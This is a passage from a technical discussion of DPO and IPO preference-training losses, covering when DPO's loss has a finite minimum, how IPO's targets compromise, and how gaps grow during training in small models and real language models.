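Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, argues that a single target is too rigid and may be too conservative on the more informative pairs. According to Rho, DPO pushes βh towards the true difference in reward, whereas IPO pushes it towards 1/2 on every pair (Rho writes β for both coefficients). IPO therefore regularises by strengthening the learning signal on close pairs, where the true difference is below 1/2, and weakening it on clear ones.

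This accurately describes what IPO does with a single label, but DPO doesn't distinguish close pairs from clear ones on a single label either. DPO can match a finite difference in reward only when outcomes are mixed, and IPO's gaps vary then too. If y beats y′ in a share p of comparisons, that share of the labels pulls the gap towards T and the rest pull it towards −T. With only these two responses, the gap settles at (2p − 1)T, which is 0.2T for a win rate of 60%, 0.6T for 80% and 0.98T for 99%. With more responses, the gap between any two depends on the difference in their average win rates, so it can vary even between unanimous pairs.

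Something similar can happen across different prompts, because a squared loss fits the average target over examples that the model can't tell apart. If the shorter response wins 60% of the time among otherwise similar pairs, a model that hasn't memorised individual pairs would learn a gap of about 0.2T in favour of the shorter response. IPO therefore responds to how consistently one kind of response wins, but winning 99.99% of the time has almost the same effect as winning 99%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues chose a bounded Ψ to limit the influence of such differences.

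Rho's dividing line of 1/2 also assumes that both methods use the same coefficient. IPO with τ = 0.01 has a target gap of 50, and DPO with β = 0.1 has its optimum at the same gap when the reward difference is 5. Whether IPO pushes a given pair further than DPO would thus depend on how the developer tunes each method.

Hu and colleagues make a broader criticism of both IPO and DPO. The two losses apply the same regularisation to every prompt, so they move the policy away from the reference even where the reference is already ideal. Suppose 80% of raters prefer y to y′ and the reference model already generates y 80% of the time. With coefficients of 1, the optimal policy generates y 84% of the time under IPO and 94% under DPO. This is a fault if the aim is to reproduce the raters' split. But IPO is meant to raise the win rate and DPO to raise the reward, so both should favour the more popular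 response more than the reference does.

### The evidence from Margin Adaptive DPO

Rho's alternative trains a reward model, then uses its estimated reward difference to reweight DPO's loss on each pair. This raises the effective target on close pairs and lowers it on clear ones. Rho trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 pairs from Reddit TL;DR and used Gemini 3 Flash to compare the summaries on 1,000 held-out examples. The method's net win rate (wins minus losses) was 65 to 68 percentage points against IPO, depending on the sampling temperature, and 31 to 35 points against ordinary DPO.

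Rho takes the new method's large margin over IPO as a sign that IPO's uniform regularisation is too rigid for this task. The new method's reward model gave it an advantage over both IPO and DPO, but it beat DPO by much less, so IPO probably did perform badly here. The reason is less clear, because Rho tried only three coefficients, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, which correspond to target gaps of 50, 10 and 5. Hu and colleagues, working with a different model and dataset, used a coefficient of 0.5, which an earlier comparison had found to work best for IPO. This gives a target gap of 1, well outside Rho's range. IPO's target may therefore have been too loose in Rho's experiment, rather than too restrictive.

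Rho also tested the two parts of the method separately. Pushing harder on close pairs alone gave a net win rate of 80 to 83 points over the original model, compared with 42 to 45 for ordinary DPO. Pushing less on clear pairs alone gave 48 to 52. Most of the benefit therefore came from pushing harder on close pairs. According to Rho, IPO already does this, so IPO should have shared some of the benefit if that account were complete. Rho acknowledges that the experiments cover one model family and one task, and does not claim that the method is better in general.

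The results suggest that it helps to know how much better the winner is. A method that sets different targets for different pairs needs a source for this information other than the win-or-loss label. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lists several DPO variants that use differences in response quality or graded ratings of preference strength. One common approach is to subtract a margin from βh inside DPO's sigmoid, which *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes in a general form.

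Subtracting a "target margin" doesn't give DPO a finite target. Xu and colleagues point out that it shifts the loss curve sideways, but the loss still falls as the gap grows, however large the gap is, so the loss for a pair with one recorded outcome still has no minimum. A squared loss can give each pair its own finite target, as in the method of Fisch and colleagues, which takes the targets from a reward model. These targets are only as good as the reward model. Without a reward model or some other measure of preference strength, a developer has no basis for giving one single-label pair a larger target than another.

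## Which datasets give DPO a finite solution

DPO's loss has no minimum on a single pair with one recorded outcome. When a prompt has three or more responses, the same response can appear in several pairs, and the comparisons on one pair can limit the gap between the responses in another, so whether the loss has a minimum depends on all the comparisons for that prompt. If the policy can set each response's probability freely, there is an exact test for whether a minimum exists.

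### The test

Holliday and colleagues apply Ford's 1957 theorem to DPO. Ford's condition is that the win graph is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. If this condition holds, then for every β exactly one policy minimises the loss, and that policy gives every response a probability above zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives Ford's condition as both necessary and sufficient for a unique solution. In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Butler and Whelan (2000) state the condition for sports teams: the best-fitting scores are all finite unless the teams can be split into two groups, one of which won every game between them.

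DPO has no finite solution when there is such a division. Let f(y) = log(π(y)/πref(y)), so that the log-ratio gap is h(y, y′) = f(y) − f(y′). Suppose the responses in group A have beaten some of those in group B and never lost to any. If we raise f by the same amount for every response in A, the gaps within each group stay the same, while the gap grows on every comparison between the groups. Group A won all of those comparisons, so the loss falls. Repeating this step always lowers the loss further, so no policy minimises it.

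If the graph is strongly connected, this can't happen. When the n responses are sorted by f, with a difference of S between the highest and the lowest, some two neighbours are at least S/(n − 1) apart. Some response below that gap must have beaten one above it, because strong connectivity rules out a group that never lost to the rest. On that comparison, h is at most −S/(n − 1), so the loss −log σ(βh) is greater than βS/(n − 1). The total loss therefore grows without bound as S increases, and the minimum is at a finite S. The loss is also strictly convex in the gaps, so only one set of gaps reaches the minimum.

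At that minimum, each gap is the difference between two finite Bradley–Terry scores, divided by β, so doubling β halves every gap.

DPO's loss may have many minima with positive probabilities if no chain of comparisons links two groups of responses, because the data don't determine the odds between the groups. IPO has the same problem.

### One certain winner is not enough to break DPO

Suppose a beat b, b beat c, and a and c each won one of their two comparisons. The pair a, b is deterministic because a won their only comparison. But DPO still has a finite solution, because the wins form a cycle through all three responses: a beat b, b beat c, and c beat a.

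Butler and Whelan mention a property of the best-fitting scores that makes the solution easy to find: each response's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Response a won two of its three comparisons. By symmetry, the gap between a and b equals the gap between b and c. If d stands for β times this gap, then

σ(d) + 2σ(2d) = 2,

which gives d ≈ 0.42. The fitted chance of a beating b is therefore only 60%, although a has always won. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the policy gives a, b and c probabilities of about 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21. With β = 0.1, it gives a about 0.985.

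The single loss to c holds a back against b as well, because DPO can't choose its three gaps independently. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, compare DPO with a model that can predict every pair separately. They show that such a model minimises the loss only by predicting infinite log odds wherever one response always wins. DPO's gaps are differences between scores, so they have to satisfy

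h(a, b) + h(b, c) + h(c, a) = 0.

If h(a, b) and h(b, c) went to infinity, h(c, a) would go to minus infinity, and the loss on the comparison that c won would go to infinity.

This qualifies the argument of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues about certain winners. DPO's regularisation disappears when a group of responses never loses to any response outside it. With only two responses, a certain winner forms such a group by itself. In larger datasets, a deterministic pair may leave the regularisation in place.

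The condition also implies that DPO's β has a lasting effect on a prompt only if the prompt's labels conflict. A strongly connected graph always contains a directed cycle, so either raters disagreed about the same pair or their choices form a longer cycle that no ranking can reproduce.

### Where the probability goes when the test fails

Butler and Whelan classify pairs by the paths of arrows between them. If paths lead in both directions between y and y′, the fitted probability that y beats y′ is strictly between 0 and 1. If paths lead only from y to y′, that probability is 1, even if nobody compared the two directly. In DPO, the odds of y against y′ then grow without limit.

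When raters have compared every pair at least once, the graph has a single top group, whose members can all reach each other and have never lost to a response outside it. Holliday and colleagues extend their formula to this case by giving the top group all the probability. If the group has one member, that response gets probability 1. If it has several, the reference policy and the comparisons among those responses determine how the probability is divided.

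For example, suppose that a and b have each beaten the other once and that both have beaten c. The top group is {a, b}. DPO keeps the reference model's odds between a and b but drives the probability of c to zero at every β. IPO also keeps those odds, but puts c one target gap, T = 1/(2τ), below a and b. With a uniform reference, c has a probability of 0.23 at τ = 1 and 0.003 at τ = 0.1.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect responses that never win, like c, to be much more common in real data than responses that beat everything. If a dataset has many responses but few comparisons, many will appear only once or twice, and some of those will lose every time. Losing once is weak evidence, so they argue that the policy should stay close to the reference on such responses. DPO's loss is instead lowest when their probability is zero.

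A developer can find these cases before training, once the comparisons have been labelled. Butler and Whelan point to a standard algorithm that traces every chain of arrows in time proportional to the cube of the number of items, which is negligible for the few responses a prompt usually has. The labels are needed because, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out, choosing comparisons that link all the responses does not guarantee a finite solution. Ford's condition also depends on which responses win.

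Replacing the sigmoid with another curve of similar shape does not solve this problem. According to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), the solution also fails to exist in the Thurstone model, which uses the normal distribution. The paper instead alters the win counts so that the graph is always strongly connected. Label smoothing changes DPO's data in a similar way.

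### How often real data pass

A prompt with only one comparison never meets the condition for a finite solution, because its data contain a preference in only one direction. Labelling the same pair again helps only if the second rater disagrees with the first.

If all the labels for a prompt come from one consistent ranking, DPO has no finite solution, however many responses are added, because the top response never loses. This is true of the 45 pairs produced by a rater who ranks ten responses. It is also true when a language-model judge scores each response and labels pairs by comparing the scores. If a dataset keeps only the majority's choice on each pair, DPO has a finite solution for a prompt only when those choices include a cycle that runs through every response.

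Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the great majority of their prompts must fail the condition for a finite solution. Fisch and colleagues assume in their own result that no two pairs share a response, which they consider fairly realistic because datasets often have only one or a few labels per example, while policies have billions of parameters.

A real policy can't adjust its response probabilities for each prompt separately, and this could restore a finite solution. If the network represents two prompts similarly and their labels conflict, a change that lowers the loss on one will raise it on the other. The general results for logistic regression that Butler and Whelan's analysis relies on suggest when this is enough to give a finite solution. Where the log-ratios are linear in the policy's parameters, DPO's loss has no minimum if some change to the parameters raises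 the gap on at least one training pair and lowers it on none. A network large enough to fit every label in its training set probably meets this condition, even though it shares its weights across prompts.

When many people rate each prompt, most win graphs can be strongly connected, as in OpenAI's CoVal dataset. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries, who each ranked four responses per prompt for up to 20 prompts. Holliday and colleagues analysed 1,399 profiles from this dataset, each a set of rankings of the same four responses by about 17 raters on average, and found that 1,320 of them (94%) have a strongly connected win graph.

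A profile with 17 raters fails only if all 17 follow the pattern. Even if each rater independently had a 90% chance of putting the same response last, all 17 would do so only about 17% of the time. A full ranking of four responses also gives six comparisons, so each profile contains up to about 100 comparisons.

CoVal's raters are especially likely to disagree. The prompts concern contested questions of value, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, and a language model wrote the responses to represent different points of view. On questions with a clearly correct answer, 17 raters would agree more often, so more profiles would fail to give DPO a finite solution.

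To test whether real networks reach the predicted solution, Holliday and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral-Nemo models with DPO on CoVal profiles. The resulting probabilities of the four responses matched the formula's predictions very closely. This is good evidence that the theory describes language models when a finite solution exists and training covers a small, fixed set of responses. It is less informative about ordinary training runs, which spread a few steps over thousands of prompts.

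### A strict order of three responses

The simplest dataset with more than two responses that fails the test is the strict order, in which a beat both b and c, and b beat c. DPO can lower its loss towards zero by widening all three gaps together, so the policy tends to π(a) = 1 at every β, however unlikely a was under the reference model.

IPO tries to set all three gaps to T, which is impossible. If h(a, b) and h(b, c) are both T, then h(a, c) is their sum, 2T. The loss is lowest at a compromise. Let u = h(a, b) and v = h(b, c). IPO minimises

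(u − T)² + (v − T)² + (u + v − T)².

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives 2u + v = 2T, and the derivative with respect to v gives u + 2v = 2T. Both equations hold only at u = v = 2T/3. Since T = 1/(2τ), the gaps are

h(a, b) = h(b, c) = 1/(3τ) and h(a, c) = 2/(3τ).

The two neighbouring pairs each fall short of their target by T/3, and the pair (a, c) overshoots its target by T/3. The table gives the resulting probabilities for a uniform reference policy.

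| Coefficient (τ for IPO, β for DPO) | IPO: a, b, c | DPO: a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.345, 0.333, 0.322 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.448, 0.321, 0.230 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.964, 0.034, 0.001 | 1, 0, 0 |

The general solution gives the same gaps. Against an opponent drawn uniformly from the three responses, a, b and c win 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6 of the time, counting a response as winning half the time against itself. Neighbouring win rates differ by 1/3, and dividing by τ gives the gap of 1/(3τ).

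Holliday and colleagues solve the problem for any number of responses and raters, provided that every rater ranks all the responses. In their solution for a single ranking of m responses, adjacent responses are 1/(mτ) apart. The gap between the first and last is (m − 1)/(mτ), which approaches 1/τ as m grows. In a long ranking, IPO therefore separates the first and last responses by almost twice the target gap but barely separates adjacent ones. With ten responses and τ = 1, for example, adjacent responses are only 0.1 apart.

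Because of the compromise, further evidence that a is best can make an IPO policy less likely to produce a. Suppose the dataset at first contains only two comparisons, a over b and b over c. IPO can then meet both targets exactly, and with τ = 1 and a uniform reference, the probability of a is 0.51. Adding a third comparison, in which a beats c, lowers this to 0.45. The new label agrees with the other two, but it sets a target of T for the gap between a and c, which was already 2T. DPO doesn't have this problem, because its loss on any comparison that a wins always falls as a's lead grows.

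Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained both losses on this dataset. Their policy was a softmax over three adjustable numbers, one per response, so it met the assumption of complete freedom. They ran the Adam optimiser for 18,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, drawing nine comparisons at random for each step, and repeated every run with 10 seeds. At every regularisation coefficient they tried, DPO converged to a policy that always chose a. IPO kept the policy from becoming deterministic when the regularisation was strong. The results hardly varied between seeds.

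The experiment confirms the calculation, but the training was extremely long for so little data. Each of the three comparisons entered the loss about 54,000 times, whereas language-model training may use each pair only once or a few times. How far a short run gets depends on the speed of training as well as on where the loss is lowest.

### Many responses and few comparisons

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' simulation with 1,000 equally good responses is closer to the sparse data of language models. With only 1,000 random comparisons, DPO drove the probabilities of some responses down to about e⁻⁵⁷, although the correct value for each was 1/1,000.

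With as many comparisons as responses, each response wins once and loses once on average. By chance, about 37% never win and about 37% never lose, and both groups include the responses that the sample misses altogether. Roughly 600 of the 1,000 responses therefore lack a win, a loss or both. One such response is enough to fail the test, because the win graph is then not strongly connected. The simulation would have needed nearly 10,000 comparisons for a 90% chance of passing.

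Accurate scores also require far more data than the simulation had. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* proves that, with random comparisons, the estimated scores approach the true ones as the number of items grows, if the comparisons are denser by a logarithmic factor than is needed to link all the items. Linking 1,000 responses takes about 3,500 random comparisons, before that factor is applied.

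IPO's loss has a minimum on such data, but the solution can be extreme. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that with a low coefficient, both methods ended far from the uniform policy. Chains of comparisons contribute to this. If a beat b, b beat c and c beat d, and the sample has no other comparisons involving them, IPO sets each of the three gaps to T, so the gap between a and d is 3T. At τ = 0.1 this is 15, or odds of about 3.3 million to one between two equally good responses. This exceeds the limit of 1/τ on IPO's gaps, which holds for the full set of win rates but not always for a small sample. Raising τ shrinks all these gaps in proportion, which is why strong regularisation brought IPO, but not DPO, close to uniform.

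Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' smaller simulation uses 100 responses and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons. DPO begins to have a finite solution within that range. The table gives approximate values for random comparisons between equally good responses.

| Comparisons among 100 responses | Responses expected to lack a win or a loss | Chance of a strongly connected win graph |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | close to 0 |
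| 300 | 10 | under 0.1% |
| 500 | 1.3 | 27% |
| 700 | 0.2 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

At every coefficient tested, IPO approached the uniform policy with a fraction of the comparisons that DPO needed. At the lower coefficients, this reflects a real difference between the losses, because only IPO had a finite solution.

At the upper end, much of IPO's advantage may come from the scale of the coefficients. When a response's win rate p against another is close to one half, log(p/(1 − p)) is about 4(p − ½), so DPO's gap between the two responses is about 4(p − ½)/β. IPO's gap is (p − ½)/τ, so DPO's is about four times as large when β and τ are equal. The ratio is nearly the same in the four-comparison example, where with both coefficients at 1 the gap between a and b is 0.42 for DPO and would be 0.1 for IPO.

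For small gaps, the KL divergence from the uniform policy grows with the square of the gaps, so DPO's divergence would be about 16 times IPO's on the same data. When the gaps come from chance variation, the divergence is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, so DPO would need roughly 16 times as many comparisons to match IPO. Setting β to 4τ would remove most of the difference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use one symbol for both coefficients and seem to have compared the methods at equal values.

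The design also favours strong regularisation, because the correct policy and the reference policy are the same. A method that never moved from the reference would have scored perfectly without any data. If some responses had truly been better than others, keeping the policy near uniform would have lowered its score, and IPO's lead would probably have been smaller. The design is a less convincing explanation for the 1,000-response result, because DPO has no finite solution there for any β.

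## How the probabilities move during training

The minimum of a loss shows where unlimited training would end, but real runs stop after a fixed number of steps. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that preference training methods share the same optimal policy in theory, but reaching it would take full data coverage and infinite computation, so the choice of loss and optimiser affects the result. With DPO and IPO on a one-sided pair, even the limits differ, and a short calculation gives the whole path to each.

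### The path of DPO's gap

Suppose a prompt has two responses, the data contain one comparison between them, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. The policy has one adjustable logit per response, so h is the winner's logit minus the loser's. Gradient descent changes each logit in proportion to the slope of the loss. If the steps are small, the logits change approximately smoothly over time t, which is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

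The slope of DPO's loss with respect to h is −βσ(−βh). The winner's logit rises at the rate βσ(−βh) and the loser's falls at the same rate, so

dh/dt = 2βσ(−βh) = 2β/(1 + e^(βh)).

Let u = exp(βh), which is 1 at the start. Then du/dt = 2β²u/(1 + u), or (1 + 1/u) du = 2β² dt, and integrating both sides gives

u + log u = 2β²t + 1.

Xu and colleagues derive the same solution with the factor of 2 absorbed into the unit of time. When u is large, log u is negligible compared with u, so h is close to (1/β) · log(2β²t). The gap never stops growing, but each doubling of the training time adds only (log 2)/β to it, which is 6.9 when β = 0.1 and 0.69 when β = 1.

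| β | Time to reach h = 5 | Time to reach h = 50 | Gap at t = 1,000 | Gap at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 506 | 5,700 | 9.8 | 528 |
| 0.1 | 57 | 7,600 | 29 | 99 |
| 1 | 76 | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 7.6 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | over 10²¹⁴ | 1.2 | 1.9 |

β has two opposing effects on this path. The gap's starting speed equals β, so a small β makes for a slow start. The slope then begins to shrink when βh reaches about 1, which happens at a larger gap when β is small. At t = 1,000 the run with β = 0.1 has gone furthest, because β = 0.01 is still in its slow start. By t = 1,000,000 the order is the one that developers expect, with smaller values of β allowing larger gaps.

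DPO's limit on this pair is the same at every β, but the result of a finite run depends on β. With β = 10, the odds after a million units of time are 6.8:1 in favour of the winning response, so the losing response still has a probability of 13%.

### The path of IPO's gap

The slope of IPO's loss, (h − T)², is 2(h − T). Again the two logits move in opposite directions, so

dh/dt = 4(T − h), and h = T(1 − e^(−4t)).

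Under IPO, each unit of time closes 98% of the remaining distance to the target gap, T = 1/(2τ), whatever τ is. IPO doesn't have DPO's long slow phase, because the slope of its loss shrinks only as the gap approaches the target.

The speed depends on how the loss is scaled. A developer could multiply the loss by τ, and the derivation by Xu and colleagues uses (τh − ½)², which equals τ²(h − T)². All three versions have their minimum at T, but the time training takes to cover 99% of the distance to T differs greatly between them.

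| Loss | Rate | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (h − T)² | 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| τ(h − T)² | 4τ | 1.2 | 12 | 115 |
| (τh − ½)² | 4τ² | 1.2 | 115 | 11,500 |

An IPO run can therefore stop short of its target too. With τ = 0.01 and the last version of the loss, the gap at t = 1,000 is about 16, a third of the target of 50. The policy is then closer to the reference than one would expect from the coefficient alone, and two developers who both report "IPO with τ = 0.01" may get quite different models.

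### Does DPO ignore the reference?

As earlier sections showed, DPO's optimum on a one-sided pair doesn't depend on the reference policy, but the policy reached after finite training depends heavily on it. h starts from zero and its equation contains no reference probabilities, so in a given time training multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever they began. With β = 1, that factor is about 2,000 at t = 1,000. If the reference odds are even, the winner's odds become about 2,000:1, but if the reference favours the loser by 1,000 to 1, they become only about 2:1.

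Early stopping thus regularises DPO. If training on a single unanimous pair stops at gap h, the resulting policy is the one that would be optimal for a win rate of σ(βh). With β = 0.1, stopping at t = 57 is equivalent to a win rate of 62%, and stopping at t = 1,000 to one of 95%.

This protection is weaker than it may seem, because the equivalent win rate depends on the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and how often each pair appears, and developers usually choose these for other reasons. Doubling the learning rate has the same effect as doubling the training time. IPO's target, by contrast, does not change if training runs longer than planned.

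*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* models the stopping point directly. It assumes that training on a pair effectively ends when the slope of the loss falls below some tolerance δ, which stands for the combined effects of noise, a falling learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting βσ(−βh) = δ gives a final gap of

h = (1/β) · log(β/δ − 1), for β above 2δ.

If β is below 2δ, the slope is under the tolerance from the start and the policy hardly moves. The final gap is largest when β is about 4.6δ and shrinks as β increases further.

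The paper tests this by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on HelpSteer3 preference pairs at 14 values of β. Every run used plain stochastic gradient descent with the same learning rate. The table gives some of the results on held-out pairs.

| β | Mean gap | KL divergence from the reference, per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.0025 | 152 | 1.00 |
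| 0.01 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.01 |

The rise and fall match the model, with a fitted δ of about 0.0006. This isn't an independent test, because δ was estimated from the same runs. The average gap was also only about a third of what the formula gives for a single pair. The right-hand side of the peak matters most in practice, because developers usually choose β between 0.01 and 0.2. On that side, a larger β kept the trained model closer to the reference, and the KL divergence fell about fiftyfold between β = 0.01 and β = 0.3.

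These runs probably ended because training slowed down, not because they had reached a minimum. Raising β thirtyfold cut the gap h only sixfold, whereas the stopping formula predicts a fall of about thirteenfold. A finite optimum could also make the gap fall, if conflicting labels on similar prompts limited the gaps, but βh is fixed at such an optimum, so the gap should have fallen thirtyfold.

Other runs in the same paper show the slowdown over time. With β = 0.01 on UltraFeedback, a dataset of pairs labelled by GPT-4, the KL divergence per token was 0.47 after half a pass through the data and 0.81 after six passes. More than half of the increase came in the first twelfth of training, although a falling learning rate may partly explain this.

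### Choosing when to stop

DPO's loss does not measure how far the policy has moved, so a developer who relies on early stopping needs another measure. The loss depends only on βh, so a gap of 100 with β = 0.01 gives the same loss as a gap of 50 with β = 0.02. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, two UltraFeedback runs with these values of β, and learning rates chosen to offset them, had nearly identical validation losses from the end of the first pass onwards. However, the KL divergence of the run with the smaller β was about three times as large. In a similar comparison on HelpSteer3, it was about ten times as large. Tracking the gap h, or an estimate of the KL divergence, would reveal the difference.

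A developer can also use scores from a reward model to judge each pair separately. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a reward model often labels the pairs, marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. DPO then keeps raising βh on every pair instead of fitting it to the difference in score. Huang and colleagues subtract the size of the current βh from the size of the score difference, and train on the pairs where the remainder is largest. This leaves out pairs that the policy already separates by as much as the scores justify. On two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, training on the top 40% of pairs by this measure worked better than selecting by either quantity alone. However, the method chooses pairs before training, so βh can still overshoot the score difference on the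 chosen pairs later.

### Why Adam weakens the brake

Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The size of each step therefore depends on how consistent recent gradients are and hardly at all on their magnitude.

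Both of Adam's averages contain the factor β from DPO's slope, so it cancels. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* works out when this cancellation fails. Adam adds a small constant to the denominator, 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch, which matters only if the gradients are about as small. The paper estimates the threshold at the start of training as β ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and β ≈ 10⁻⁵ for a Mamba-2 model on another dataset. At ordinary values of β, Adam therefore removes the slow start that a small β causes under gradient descent. The gap at which training stalls becomes roughly proportional to 1/β, so β behaves more like the regularisation coefficient that users take it to be.

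The other, less welcome consequence is that Adam also largely compensates for the slowdown of DPO under gradient descent, which occurs because the factor σ(−βh) shrinks as the gap grows. In the earlier example of a single pair with two free logits, Adam's usual settings allow the average of the squared gradients to shrink by at most 0.1% per step, and its square root by about 0.05%. Once the pair is well separated, the gap grows at a pace that the average can follow, so βh rises steadily by up to about 0.5 per 1,000 steps. Under gradient descent, βh grows logarithmically, and each further rise of 0.5 takes 65% as much training as all the training before it. Under Adam, it grows in proportion to the number of steps until the gradients become so small that the constant in the denominator dominates.

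In a language model this compensation is less complete, because Adam rescales the gradient of each parameter, not of each pair. While many pairs are still poorly fitted, their gradients dominate Adam's averages, and a well-separated pair contributes little to each step. Late in training, the model has fitted nearly every pair and the gradient as a whole is small. The compensation is strongest then, and an unlimited gap also does the most harm.

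Adam doesn't change where either loss has its minimum, so IPO's gap still has its resting point at T and DPO's still has none. Xu and colleagues show that, for a single pair, Adam multiplies the speed of h by a positive factor that varies during training. The logarithmic law for DPO and the exponential law for IPO therefore may not hold when time is counted in steps.

### Gaps measured in language models

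Xu and colleagues compared these predictions with training runs. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. They paired correct answers with incorrect ones, so the labels were free of noise. They used AdamW and LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and keeps the original weights fixed. The DPO and IPO coefficients were both 0.1, which gives IPO a target gap of 5.

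At step 2,000 the DPO gap was 1,540, while the IPO gap hovered around 5. (A table in the same paper lists the DPO figure at step 3,000.) With four pairs per step, 2,000 steps are about 16 passes through the data. A gap of 1,540 is extreme even for long responses. Because the experiment cut sequences off at 512 tokens, the log-probability of each token in both responses must have changed by at least 1.5 on average.

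The contrast held on other data and other models, although IPO often ended well away from its target.

| Setting | DPO gap | IPO gap (target 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 11,600 MATH pairs | 465 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 257 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, MBPP (short programs) | 160 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 305 | 5.0 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 629 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 204 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 504 | 7.2 |

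On the larger MATH set, 3,000 steps cover each pair about once, so IPO may not have had time to reach its target. At step 1,000, four DPO runs that differed only in their random seed had gaps of 152, 348, 785 and 2,219, whereas the IPO gaps were between 4.9 and 7.1. A developer who limits DPO by stopping early therefore has little control over how large the gap will be after a given number of steps.

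To check IPO's target more closely, Xu and colleagues varied τ in runs of 1,000 steps.

| τ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target gap | 50 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Measured gap | 45.9 | 26.2 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.9 |

The measured gap agrees well with large targets but poorly with small ones, and the last value is almost double its target and out of order. On average, the measured gap was off by 33%. Xu and colleagues attribute the poor agreement to measurement noise, which is plausible because changing the seed alone moved the gap by about 2. The sweep shows that τ sets the scale of the gap in a real model, but not that a developer can use τ to distinguish a target of 2.5 from one of 5.

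The evidence for DPO's logarithmic growth is much weaker. Xu and colleagues fitted the equation for u to the gaps, with a free slope and intercept, and it explained 85% of the variation. To match the actual gap sizes, they also had to replace β with a fitted constant that they cannot yet predict. It was β/4.4 for the 500 problems and about β/1.9 for the full datasets. Even with β/4.4, the one-pair equation would need a time of more than 10¹⁸ to reach a gap of 1,540, and with β itself it would need about 10⁶⁸. Updating a language model's weights changes a gap much faster than updating two free logits does, but not by factors this large.

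In a smaller experiment with two responses per prompt, the gap rose from 11 at step 50 to 156 at step 300. It grew about fourteenfold while the number of steps grew sixfold, so growth was faster than linear. This may be partly because the learning rate was still rising during the first 50 steps. With four or more responses per prompt, a logarithmic curve fitted better than a straight line in two cases and worse in one, with only six measurements in each.

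Shared weights probably explain much of the excess. A pair with βh = 154 has essentially no gradient of its own, so other pairs must have pushed it there. Gradients from pairs the model still gets wrong change weights that also affect the pairs it gets right, and Adam keeps those changes large. Under IPO, a pair pushed past its target produces a gradient that pulls it back. DPO produces no such gradient on data without conflicting labels, so the overshoot remains.

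Within a few thousand steps, on clean labels and with ordinary settings, DPO's gaps can grow to hundreds of times the size at which IPO's settle. The slowdown described by the one-pair equation was far too weak to prevent this. The experiments cannot show that DPO's gaps grow forever, because the learning rate fell almost to zero by the end of each run, which stopped any further change.

### The direction in which DPO's weights grow

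When a model can fit every label, DPO's loss has no minimum, and the weights must keep moving for the loss to keep falling. Sasaki and Sato (2026) derive the direction of this movement in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*. They treat the gap on each pair as a linear function of the change in the weights, which is accurate while that change is small. They also assume that the pairs are separable, meaning that some change in the weights makes every gap positive.

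Under these assumptions DPO is the same as logistic regression, a standard method for sorting data into two classes, so a 2018 theorem by Soudry and colleagues applies. The weight change grows without limit, but its direction settles on the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest gap in the dataset as large as possible for a given length of change. This direction depends only on the hardest pairs, called support pairs.

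The strict order of three responses from the previous section is a simple example. With one free logit per response, the gaps are exactly linear, so no approximation is needed. The smallest gap is largest when a, b and c are equally spaced, so under DPO the gaps h(a, b), h(b, c) and h(a, c) approach the ratio 1:1:2 in the long run. IPO's solution has the same ratio. Both methods therefore push the policy in the same direction on this dataset, but IPO stops after a finite distance.

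On larger datasets the two directions generally differ, because IPO's squared loss gives weight to every pair while DPO's limit depends only on the support pairs. Recording the same comparison a hundred times would change IPO's compromise between conflicting targets but not DPO's final direction. β doesn't affect DPO's final direction either, because in the linear model it multiplies every pair's gradient by the same number, which changes only how fast the weights move along their path.

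Sasaki and Sato looked for signs of this in real models by adding up σ(−βh) for each pair during training. The sum measures how much the pair has contributed to the weights. If all 1,000 pairs in the experiments contributed equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the total.

| Model | Share held by the top 10% of pairs, early | Later |
|---|---|---|
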